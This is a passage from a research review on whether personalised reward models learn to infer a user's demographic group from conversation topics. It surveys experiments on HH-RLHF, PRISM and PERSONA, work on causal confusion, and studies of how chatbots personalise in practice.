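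This version shows that overlap can fail because of the responses as well as the people. In one of the paper's examples, if language models always answer professional questions formally, no labels exist for informal answers to them. Assigning the prompts to different people wouldn't help, because nobody would see an informal answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also distinguish absent combinations from rare ones. If a combination never occurs, more data of the same kind can't identify the preference without further assumptions. If it is rare, enough data eventually will, but the amount needed grows quickly as the combination becomes rarer. Their example uses two response features whose differences within a pair are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Only pairs in which one response is better on one feature and worse on the other help show how much each feature matters, at least when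 the labels are free of noise. These make up 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of all pairs, which is 50% when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. In their experiments on users with different objectives, accuracy on mismatched test cases fell as the correlation between objective and prompt rose.

### The incentive to use the profile

The invented example shows how much less a model gains from the profile when the topic already predicts most of the labels. The penalties are averages per label, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

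| | Correlated data | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty without the profile | 0.5623 | 0.6881 |
| Lowest penalty with the profile | 0.5114 | 0.5556 |
| Saving from using the profile | 0.051 | 0.133 |
| Best accuracy without the profile | 75% | 55% |
| Best accuracy with the profile | 79% | 75% |

Using the profile reduces the loss 2.6 times as much on the independent data as on the correlated data. If A wrote 99% of the prompts, the reduction would fall to 0.006 nats, and at 100% it would be zero.

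In the correlated data, nearly nine tenths of the reduction in loss from using the profile comes from the 10% of labels that B supplies. A model that ignores the profile predicts A's choices almost as well as possible, with an excess loss of 0.007 nats per label, but its excess loss on B's choices is 0.45 nats per label. The shortcut mainly worsens predictions for group B, whose labels have little weight in the average loss that training minimises.

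On new data with the same correlation, a model that ignores the profile is only 4 percentage points less accurate than one that uses it, a gap that a developer could easily attribute to noisy labels. Even on *Personalized RewardBench*, reward models without access to any profile score above chance, which the paper attributes to a partial overlap between individual users' criteria and general preferences.

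Even with a smaller incentive, the model may still learn to use the profile. Over 1,000 labels, 0.051 nats per label adds up to 51 nats, which is overwhelming statistical evidence that the groups differ, and a model trained for long enough should learn the difference. The model is more likely to ignore the profile on narrow topics. With 20 labels, about two of them from B, using the profile reduces the total loss by only about 1 nat, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting small patterns, could then lead it to predict from the topic alone.

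### Telling the faults apart

Correlated data can cause three faults that produce similar-looking predictions. A model that isn't given the user's profile may weight the groups wrongly for its purpose. A model that is given the profile may have too few labels for rare pairings of user and topic, or it may have enough labels but not use the profile. The predictions for a member of group B, who prefers response 1 with probability 0.30, are as follows.

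| | Correlated data | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Model has no profile | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Model has the profile but few labels from B | scattered around 0.30, or pulled towards 0.75 | closer to 0.30 |
| Model has the profile but ignores it | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Model has the profile and uses it, with ample data | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model that ignores the profile makes the same predictions as the one that never received it, so a developer who looks only at B's results could mistake one for the other. Adding a profile to the inputs fixes the model that had none but doesn't help the one that ignores it. Collecting more data with the same correlation doesn't correct wrong weights, though it helps with rare pairings.

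Changing the profile while keeping the prompt and both responses fixed helps to separate the two faults of a personalised model. If the model ignores the profile, the reward gap between the responses stays the same. If the model uses the profile but was trained on few labels from B, the gap changes, but the size of the change varies when the developer retrains on a fresh sample. Both faults can occur together, since falling back on the topic average is statistically reasonable when there are only a handful of labels from B.

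## Experiments that break the correlation at test time

The invented example shows what a model would learn from correlated data if training were ideal. Researchers can find out what real reward models learn by training them on data in which certain users mostly write certain prompts, then testing them on pairings of user and prompt that were rare or absent in that data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran the experiment closest to the situation Castricato and colleagues describe.

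### Raters with different objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF. The annotator's objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) stands in for the user attribute, and the type of prompt (an ordinary request or an attempt to elicit harmful behaviour) stands in for the topic. In the original data, ordinary requests are always judged for helpfulness and attempts to elicit harmful behaviour are always judged for harmlessness. For the mismatched cases, they used the synthetic labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had added for the opposite objective.

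They controlled the strength of the correlation with

ρ = P(prompt type matches the annotator's objective).

The objective and the prompt type are independent at ρ = 0.5, and one determines the other at ρ = 1. Each of the six training sets, with ρ from 0.5 to 1.0, had 30,000 comparisons, half under each objective. A model therefore trained on 15,000 mismatched comparisons at ρ = 0.5, 3,000 at ρ = 0.9 and none at ρ = 1. All the models received the objective as an input but not the prompt type, so the experiment concerns personalised models.

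The researchers used Llama 3 8B, without changing it, to convert each prompt and response into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. They then trained small networks to turn the embedding into a reward. For each network, they used five random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data with the same ρ as the training data.

They compared three architectures:

- The base model adds the objective to the embedding and feeds both into a three-layer network that outputs the reward. The objective is easy to neglect in this design. It is the same for both responses, so it affects the predicted choice only if the network learns to combine it with features of the text.
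- The multi-head model first compresses the embedding into 512 numbers without using the objective. It then passes these numbers to one of two smaller networks, called heads. One head trains only on comparisons judged for helpfulness and the other only on comparisons judged for harmlessness.
- The adversarial model adds a third network to the multi-head model, which tries to guess the objective from the 512 numbers. The guesser trains to be right, while the network that produces the numbers trains to make it wrong and still predict preferences accurately.

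The adversarial model's training objective is

min over the reward networks, max over the guesser, of L_R − λ L_adv,

where L_R is the penalty for wrong preference predictions, L_adv is the guesser's penalty, and λ, which was 1 here, sets the balance between them. The 512 numbers come from the text alone, so the guesser can succeed only by recognising the prompt type. At ρ = 0.9, a guesser that recognises the type will name the right objective 90% of the time. Making it fail therefore means removing information about prompt type.

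The table gives the accuracy of each model on new comparisons, in percent. Guessing would score 50.

| ρ | Matched: base | Matched: multi-head | Matched: adversarial | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multi-head | Mismatched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.6 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
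| 0.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

All three models got worse on mismatched cases as the correlation grew, even though they had the user attribute they needed. The adversarial model was the most accurate of the three on these cases at every ρ up to 0.9. A likely reason is that the helpfulness head trains mostly on ordinary requests, and its learning may not carry over to harmful requests if their 512 numbers are very different. Removing the prompt type makes the numbers for the two kinds of request more alike, so the head can apply one standard of helpfulness to both. At ρ = 0.5, the objective can't be guessed from the text, and the adversarial model's advantage over the multi-head model is only 0.8 points.

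At ρ = 1 the advantage disappears, because the training data contained no example of what someone who wants helpfulness prefers when the request is harmful. A rule that applies to every prompt fit these data as well as one that reverses for harmful requests, and hiding the prompt type provided no evidence about which is right. The validation data had no mismatched cases either, so the researchers couldn't use them to pick a version that generalises.

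Raising ρ strengthens the correlation and removes mismatched examples, so part of the decline could come from having less data on them. That can't explain all of it, because at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9 the adversarial model beat the multi-head model on mismatched cases by 2.7 and 2.6 points after training on the same data. The base model also seems to have memorised many of its mismatched training examples. At ρ = 0.9 it was right on 73.7% of the mismatched examples in its training set but only 55.9% of new ones.

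### How far the result carries over to demographics

Helpfulness and harmlessness are not demographic attributes, and they probably conflict more sharply than the preferences of most demographic groups do. Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts are also far easier to tell apart than, say, the prompts of men and women.

The size of the correlation also matters. With two equally common objectives, ρ = 0.6 means each group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.2 among its own type of prompt, the same factor as for women among PRISM's prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the three models' scores on mismatched cases by 0.4 to 0.7 points. If demographic correlations work similarly, most of PRISM's broad topics would do little damage, and the concern would be narrow topics that nearly always come from one group.

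A language model labeled the mismatched cases, while people labeled the matched ones. This may be why even the models trained at ρ = 0.5 did better on matched cases, by 2.6 points for the adversarial model. The trend within each column is therefore more informative than the gap between the matched and mismatched columns. Accuracy was also modest, at most 68.4%, and training the whole language model as a reward model could make the same errors more or less likely.

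### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on a random part of the dataset that they held back from training. Such a test set has the same ρ as the training set, so the expected accuracy is

ρ × (matched accuracy) + (1 − ρ) × (mismatched accuracy).

For the adversarial model, this rises from 65.0% at ρ = 0.5 to 68.4% at ρ = 1, and for the base model it rises from about 60.5% to 64.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched cases, the adversarial model's accuracy instead falls from 65.0% to about 61%. A developer who compared only the first set of scores would conclude that the most correlated dataset was the best.

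The ordinary score rises for two reasons. The test set contains fewer of the difficult mismatched cases, and the models get better at matched cases, probably because they have twice as many to learn from at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0.5.

A rising score is not a dependable warning sign, however. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between two qualities of the responses, with no differences between users. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and computed which response won from

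r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

The reward models received the texts and the winner of each pair, but not the scores. The researchers selected 15,000 pairs for each training set so that the differences in truthfulness and instruction following had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on conflicting pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

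| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

This time accuracy on the ordinary test fell by 1.7 points, much less than the 6.7-point drop on conflicting pairs. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is close to what a developer would get without selecting pairs.

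### Tests of personalised models on PRISM

Tests on real users have similar gaps. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, which gives each user a weighted mix of shared reward functions and learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new user with only a few ratings. The PRISM experiments kept the 1,287 participants with at least six conversations and split each person's data equally between training and test, so someone who argued about Scottish independence in the training half may well do so again in the test half.

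They also kept half of the participants out of the main training stage and adapted the model to these people using only their own training halves. This is a good test of whether the method works for new users, but it leaves the topic-demographic correlation in place. The new users come from the same recruitment and wrote their own prompts, so a topic raised mostly by Americans in training will also be raised mostly by Americans in the test.

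Personalisation made little difference in these tests. A single Bradley-Terry model for all users was right 64.4% of the time, the earlier personalised methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, and the best version of Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3%. Cai and colleagues attribute the small gains to having few ratings from each user. Alternatively, the prompt may already reveal much of what a model could learn about the user, as in the invented example, where using the profile added only 4 points on correlated data. The shortage of ratings seems the better explanation because most PRISM topics depend only weakly on demographics, but the test scores are compatible with both.

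Meta Reward Modeling was right on only 38% of comparisons for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users. These could be people whose views differ from those of others who raise the same topics. The low accuracy doesn't establish this, because with about three test conversations per user, some users would score far below average by chance.

PRISM participants rated responses only in conversations they had started themselves, so no split of the data can show what they would have preferred on a prompt they would never write. This limits any test that uses PRISM's ratings, including the one in *P-GenRM*, which covers 720 PRISM users. Researchers could select cases in which a participant raised a topic unusual for their group, such as an older person asking about finding a job. But people who choose an unusual topic may also have unusual preferences, so this would be an imperfect substitute for asking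 randomly chosen older people to rate answers about job searches.

Some tests should keep the correlation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write a PRISM user's next message, using two to four of that user's other conversations as background. A good user simulator should reproduce the topics people tend to raise, so testing it on self-written conversations makes sense.

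Simulated raters avoid PRISM's limitation because they can judge any prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on three benchmarks with constructed users. In two, users differ in which quality of a response they care about, and in the third, each user's preferences come from a different combination of existing reward models. Because the users differ in their tastes rather than their demographics, the results don't bear directly on what a model learns about demographic groups.

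No published study seems to have trained one model on correlated and independent versions of the same demographic dataset and compared the results on mismatched test cases. Such a study would directly test the warning in *PERSONA*. For now, the HH-RLHF experiment is the best evidence that the correlation can mislead a personalised model, but it shows little about how large the effect would be for age, gender or nationality.

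### Learning the individual annotator

A model that appears to have learned about a group may have learned about particular people. This problem is older than reward models for chatbots. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets whose questions or sentences were written by at most a few hundred crowdworkers. Giving the model BERT the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the smaller gains were noisy and one of the three was not statistically significant.

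BERT could also often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples, and BERT recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. F1 combines the share of the person's questions that BERT found with the share of its attributions to that person that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. A model can therefore benefit from information about who the annotator is without being given a name or a profile.

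Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from writers who had contributed nothing to the training set. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size, for all five groups of new writers. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers produced harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of one prolific writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the models had done worse because the writer was unfamiliar, not because the questions were harder.

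One recommendation is to use different annotators for training and testing. This would catch a reward model that has memorised individual annotators, but not one that relies on the correlation between demographic groups and topics, because new annotators from the same population would show the same correlation.

A model can use a demographic profile to identify an individual user. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. Their five datasets covered 2,614 American annotators and judgements such as how offensive a comment is or how safe a chatbot conversation is. The model received either the text alone or the text with the person's age, gender, race and education, with an arbitrary ID number, or with both.

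On new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people outside the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To explain the contrast, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those who shared a common combination. The improvement was largest for annotators with unique combinations and neither consistent nor substantial for the rest. The model had apparently learned, for instance, that the one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree gave low ratings, while learning little about Hispanic women in general.

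These annotators did not write the texts they rated, so a topic-demographic correlation like the one in PRISM can't explain the result. In the safety dataset, 104 people gave 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations, which is 99% of all possible pairings, yet demographics didn't help predict new people's ratings. Data in which topic is independent of demographics may therefore be necessary for learning what demographic groups prefer, but they aren't sufficient if each group has few people or the groups differ little.

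The result also makes the worry in *PERSONA* somewhat less pressing, since a model that gives everyone the majority group's opinion does less harm if the groups mostly agree. This inference is limited because rating offensiveness differs from choosing between answers about abortion, and the four attributes don't include politics, religion or occupation. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite conflicting work from 2023 by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did.

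### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause of the labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot tasks, where the true reward is known. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

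| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Moving it towards the back of the head was therefore almost always an improvement, and the reward model learned to reward that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The failing robots received higher learned rewards than robots trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

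Optimisation made the fault worse because it led the robots into situations that were rare in the comparisons, where the accompanying feature and the real cause no longer occurred together. With language models, the second stage of training changes the responses but not who asks about what. It could make an answer about heart drugs contain more jargon than any answer the cardiologists had judged, but a patient would get an answer suited to a cardiologist because of who uses the model after release.

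In *Causal Confusion*, removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robots' performance in the reaching task. A developer can't remove the topic from a conversation, because the right answer depends on it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead asked for more information about each preference. Their simulated robots had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in training, but the researchers swapped the colours at test time.

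With camera images as input, the accuracy of a standard reward model for the pulling task fell from 100% to 5%. This is much worse than the roughly 54% in the HH-RLHF experiment, because relying on colour always gives the wrong answer after the swap, while the response preferred for helpfulness is sometimes also preferred for harmlessness.

Training one reward model on four tasks raised its accuracy on the pulling task with swapped colours to 59%. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so colour was less useful across the whole dataset. A similar approach might work for conversations if cardiology prompts came mainly from doctors in one dataset and from patients in another.

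Hwang and colleagues then attached a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the model's representation of the robot's behaviour into a part that aligns with the language embedding of the reason and a part that doesn't. It trains the aligned part to explain the preference and, in the stricter version, penalises any difference in reward that comes from the other part. This raised accuracy on swapped colours in the pulling task to 98%. In a separate experiment on picking up cubes, without camera images, accuracy was 54% for the standard model, 78% when a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, and 82% when all of them did.

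Those reasons were synthetic and always named the right feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting short explanations from the people who rate chatbot responses, but real explanations may be less useful. A cardiologist who writes that an answer "uses the correct terms" explains what she liked, but the model still can't predict whether a patient with the same question would like it too.

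## Whether trained models infer the user from the topic

If the claim in *PERSONA* is right, trained language models should favour the opinions of whichever group raises a topic most. This could happen whether or not the model infers who the user is. A model might infer from a cardiology question that the user is a cardiologist, or it might only have learned that answers about cardiology should be technical. Studies of released models mostly test for inferences about the user.

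### Implicit personalisation

Implicit personalisation means guessing something about the user from the conversation and changing the answer to fit. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks what "color" a football is. The spelling suggests that the user is American, and an American football is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white kind.

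One study of implicit personalisation tests whether evidence of a user's background changes a model's answer when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. It pairs American and British English versions of the same questions and scores how much the answers differ. The average difference was about half the maximum for all seven models, which the paper counts as implicit personalisation. However, the score can't be negative, so any sensitivity to wording or randomness in the answers would also raise the average. Comparing two paraphrases in the same dialect would show how much of the difference comes from nationality.

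Researchers can't use the same method for topics, because changing the topic changes the meaning. They can instead vary the topic early in a conversation and end every conversation with the same question.

Jin and colleagues consider implicit personalisation helpful when a model adapts to the user's culture and harmful when it gives some social groups a worse education. A model that gives misinformation to people who already believe it may please them but leaves society worse off.

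### Stereotypical topics in simulated conversations

Neplenbroek and colleagues varied the topics raised earlier in a conversation. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits associated with particular groups, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men, and inserted them into template requests for advice. Each simulated user introduced themselves, sometimes stating a demographic group, and then talked to the model for six rounds. The 14,000 conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or income. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

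The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the user's group from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on the introductions and applied them later in the conversation. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones, such as a request for a story about the user at a festival from their culture. For each group, they counted the answers that mentioned that group and no other.

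The table shows results at the end of conversations in which the user had not said which group they belonged to. Each cell gives two percentages, the first after neutral topics and the second after topics associated with the group.

| Group | Gemma: probe | Gemma: indirect answers | Llama: probe | Llama: indirect answers | OLMo: probe | OLMo: indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 2.1 → 25.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.9 → 4.5 |
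| Hispanic | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 1.1 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 34.3 | 0.0 → 5.4 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 20.4 → 40.2 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 18.2 → 20.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.0 → 15.0 |

Topics clearly affected what the probes found in Gemma and Llama, but the probes predicted the models' answers poorly. After Asian-associated topics, the probe classified nearly all of Gemma's users as Asian, yet Gemma's answers almost never mentioned that group. The keyword count may have missed some cases, since its answers sometimes mentioned a fitting festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming an ethnicity.

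Even after neutral conversations about topics such as bread and watching films, the probes classified 96% of Gemma's users as male or female. They were trained only on introductions, so their output six rounds later may be partly noise. The difference between the results for neutral and stereotypical topics is more informative than either result alone.

Asking a model directly what it has inferred reveals very little. When asked at the end of these conversations, no model named the suggested group in more than 2.4% of its answers.

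The indirect questions almost require a guess. A story about a festival "from my culture" needs a culture, and if the user has talked only about miso soup and similar things, an Asian festival is a reasonable choice. Research had also found that the groups actually prefer some of the items. The experiment therefore shows that models can use topics to fill in missing demographic information, but not that they do so when the task doesn't require it. It also counts only mentions of a group, so it doesn't test whether a model adopts the group's views.

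### When the topic contradicts the user

Inferring gender from the topic is harder to defend when users have already stated their gender. For male users who had done so, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only men fell from 56.5% after neutral topics to 46.4% after stereotypically female ones, while the share that mentioned only women rose from 0.6% to 8.6%. The shift was larger for non-binary users. The share of answers that mentioned only non-binary people fell from 56.9% to 31.4%, and the share that mentioned only women rose from 13.5% to 26.3%.

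The effect was smaller in Llama. After the same topics, 3.4% of its answers to male users mentioned only women. For race, even Gemma rarely named the wrong group. When white users discussed Asian-associated topics, the probe classified 68% of them as Asian, but only 1.8% of the indirect answers mentioned only Asian people. These models' answers therefore usually follow what users say about themselves rather than the topic. The main exception is Gemma's treatment of non-binary users.

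Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the errors by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it generates text. They multiplied the probe's weights for the stated group by a constant and added the result to the activations in ten layers. For male users who had discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only men rose from 46.4% to 81.4%.

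That is also well above the 56.5% after neutral topics, so steering did more than cancel the topic's effect. It made the model bring up the user's gender more often than it otherwise would, which some users may not want. With much stronger steering, a story about a man's hobby degenerated into repeated phrases about a "son".

Steering the models towards the probe's "no information" category mostly failed for users who had not stated a group. The share of Llama's answers that mentioned only Hispanic people rose from 34.3% to 42.0%. Gemma improved slightly after stereotypically female topics, where the share of answers that mentioned only women fell from 40.2% to 34.6%. The method is therefore less useful when the model has only the topic than when it already has the right information.

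### Real conversations as demographic cues

Template conversations contain far more stereotypes than most people's chats do. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* includes more natural evidence. It tested seven models on 1,666 questions, each preceded by one of six cues to the user's age, gender or ethnicity. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's background instructions). The other two were a real conversation from PRISM and a synthetic conversation. The questions covered eight tasks, including medical advice, salary recommendations and moral judgements about disputes.

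Each cue had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of three attributes and eight tasks. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 comparisons, PRISM conversations in 9, and names in the system prompt in 1.

The nine differences after PRISM conversations might mean that models infer who the user is from ordinary chat, or they might come from the conversation topics, which the researchers did not control for. A model that has just discussed abortion rights might give a more liberal answer to the next political question whoever is asking.

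PRISM's topics depend only weakly on demographics, so this bias might be small in a large sample. However, the study used only five conversations per group, so one group could easily have two arguments about religion while another had none. The significance test treated each model response as a separate observation. With thousands of responses to the same few conversations, a chance difference between conversations could look like a difference between groups.

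The paper reasonably argues that uncontrolled influences only strengthen its advice against relying on a single cue. It also concludes that a user's conversation history does not appear to be connected to models' internal representations of explicit demographic labels, mainly because different cues produced different patterns. Differences in topic could also produce that result, and Neplenbroek and colleagues, who did examine activations, found that topics can shift them towards a demographic group.

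Holding the topic fixed would help, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) does this with Community Alignment, in which different annotators used the same opening prompts. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, that study found stronger effects from dialect and explicit statements than from names and conversation histories. This is consistent with topics having caused some of the nine differences, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

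*PERSONA* raises concerns mainly about opinions, but the models changed little on the two political tasks out of eight. Each of these tasks showed significant differences in only three of 18 comparisons across all cues, the fewest of any task.

### What deployed chatbots do

In April and May 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to turn on personalisation in their own accounts, paste in 13 standard questions and send back the answers (*Personalization Double Binds*). Each sample had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

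Most of the 22 preregistered comparisons by race or gender showed no significant difference. ChatGPT and Gemini both recommended different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods by gender, with preliminary evidence that it offered women cards with lower fees and neighbourhoods with lower incomes. Otherwise, the answers were often uniform. ChatGPT told 378 of the 387 users who received cuisine recommendations to try both Italian and Mexican food.

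The researchers then asked the underlying models some of the same questions with artificial cues. When the prompt stated the user's gender, GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men. When it stated the user's race, the model recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. In the field study, only one of the 400 ChatGPT users received that recommendation, although half of them were Black.

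This is good evidence that explicit cues exaggerate how much chatbots personalise by race and gender in practice. It is weaker evidence about inference from topics, because ChatGPT's personalisation relied mainly on a list of saved memories at the time, and 40% of its users in the study had none. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's whole conversation history, so similar users might see larger differences.

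More importantly, the study can't detect a model that associates a topic with one group's preferences and ignores the user. Such a model would give everyone the same answer to the same question, so Wang and colleagues would record no personalisation. The uniform results are evidence against widespread demographic guessing, but superficial alignment would also produce them.

### What users want

Whether uniform answers are a problem depends partly on what users want. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people, showing each person 20 of 60 chatbot questions. Two thirds wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", compared with 21% for a request to write a short piece of Python code.

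Far fewer participants wanted the answers to depend on their demographics. Black participants wanted their race taken into account for 16.7% of questions, and White participants for 11.1%. Women wanted their gender taken into account for 23.0% of questions, and men for 19.9%. A model that always guessed the user's race or gender from the topic and used its guess to tailor the answer would therefore usually go against people's wishes, even if its guesses were right.

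Giving everyone the same answer raises another worry, that answers will be too generic. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black participants rated their worry about stereotypical answers at 6.4 and about overly generic ones at 6.2. White participants' ratings were 3.6 and 4.8. Women also worried more than men about both, though the gap for generic answers was small (5.7 against 5.3). Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because avoiding one harm exposes these users to the other.

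The survey may have exaggerated participants' worry about generic answers, because the researchers first told them that default answers might suit people who were more educated, wealthy, and Asian or White. People's stated wishes also changed with experience in the field study, where 91% of ChatGPT users said they would keep using its memory feature after learning about it, but only 26% still wanted it on after seeing the answers to the standard questions.

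### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how strongly the cue signals the user's identity seem to explain much of the disagreement. GPT-4o mini gave very different film recommendations when told the user's race or gender, but not when real users asked from their own accounts. The chat interface may have added instructions that the direct tests lacked, but the gap is too large to attribute to a difference between models. Six rounds of stereotypical hobbies are probably a weaker cue than a stated identity but a stronger one than an ordinary account.

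Models also differ, as the contrast between Gemma and OLMo shows. *DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models attribute demographics to a user from a question alone, and it too found large differences between models. On average, the rate of attribution was almost the same across its six subject areas.

Results also depend on what a study measures. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the largest effects in activations, smaller ones in answers that called for a demographic guess, and almost none when users asked what the model had inferred. The field study measured recommendations, most of which didn't call for a guess. A model could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another without contradiction.

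### Separating pretraining from preference data

None of these studies shows that preference data caused the inferences. Pretraining text also links topics to groups. A model trained on millions of pages about food will associate miso soup with Japan before anyone collects preference labels.

Comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its later versions can help show where disparities between groups come from. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that mentioned demographic groups and occupations. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. This suggests those disparities come from pretraining, but the prompts stated the groups explicitly, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training.

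Later training can still change how much a model relies on demographics. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effect of a user's country (the United States or India) when the model also knew a user preference relevant to the question with the effect when it knew an unrelated preference. In Tülu, training reduced the ratio of the first effect to the second from 1.18 to 0.76, so the country came to matter relatively less when the model had relevant information about the individual. The ratio also fell in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 but rose in Qwen3.5. A control with non-demographic cues left it unclear whether these changes were specific to demographics.

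Comparing versions of a model can show when an association appears or grows, but not which feature of the training data caused it. To identify that feature, researchers would need to train copies of one pretrained model on the same prompts and responses, changing only who judges the responses to each prompt. On a chosen topic, group A would supply most of the labels for one copy, group B would supply most for another, and the two groups would supply equal numbers for a third.

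Suppose the pretrained model gives group A's preferred answer 60% of the time, and the three copies give it 75%, 50% and 62% of the time. Apart from random variation between training runs, the 25-point gap between the first two copies must come from who judged the topic, because everything else is the same. If all three copies stayed near 60%, pretraining would be the more likely source of the preference. The topic should be one that web text doesn't link strongly to either group, so that the labels can move the answer in either direction.

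The test prompts must not reveal the user's group except through the topic. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used social prompts without demographic labels and asked people to check them. The judges could still infer an attribute in 53 of 600 cases (8.8%).

Researchers should also measure both the model's answers and its guess about the user. If changing who judged the topic altered both, the model might have learned to infer the user's group from the topic. If it altered only the answers, the model would have learned to associate the topic with a kind of answer, and correcting its guess about the user would not help.

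## Sampling profiles and prompts independently

PRISM's participants rated only the conversations they had started, so the effect of the topic on their ratings can't be separated from the effect of the user. PERSONA used simulated people, so it could choose which person judged which prompt.

### How PERSONA simulates people

Castricato and colleagues started from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau publishes individual people's answers as well as totals. The totals show how many people are retired and how many were born in the Philippines, but not how many retired people were born there.

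The researchers drew some attributes from these records, and GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. They used statistical procedures to fill in other attributes, such as personality scores, which follow the distribution of a standard questionnaire on five broad traits, and quirks and mannerisms, which come from a hand-picked list. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts of each profile.

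This produced 1,586 personas with up to 33 attributes each. One is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines who gardens, talks with her hands and supports the Democrats. Another is a ten-year-old girl in the third grade who would rather draw than talk. The personas closely match the US population on the attributes that the researchers compared.

PERSONA's 33 attributes include sex but not gender identity or sexual orientation, so no field identifies non-binary people. In PRISM, the interest of non-binary participants in gender and LGBTQ+ issues was one of the clearest links between a group and a topic. Pairing prompts with personas at random can't add the views of people the profiles leave out.

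### From prompts to preference pairs

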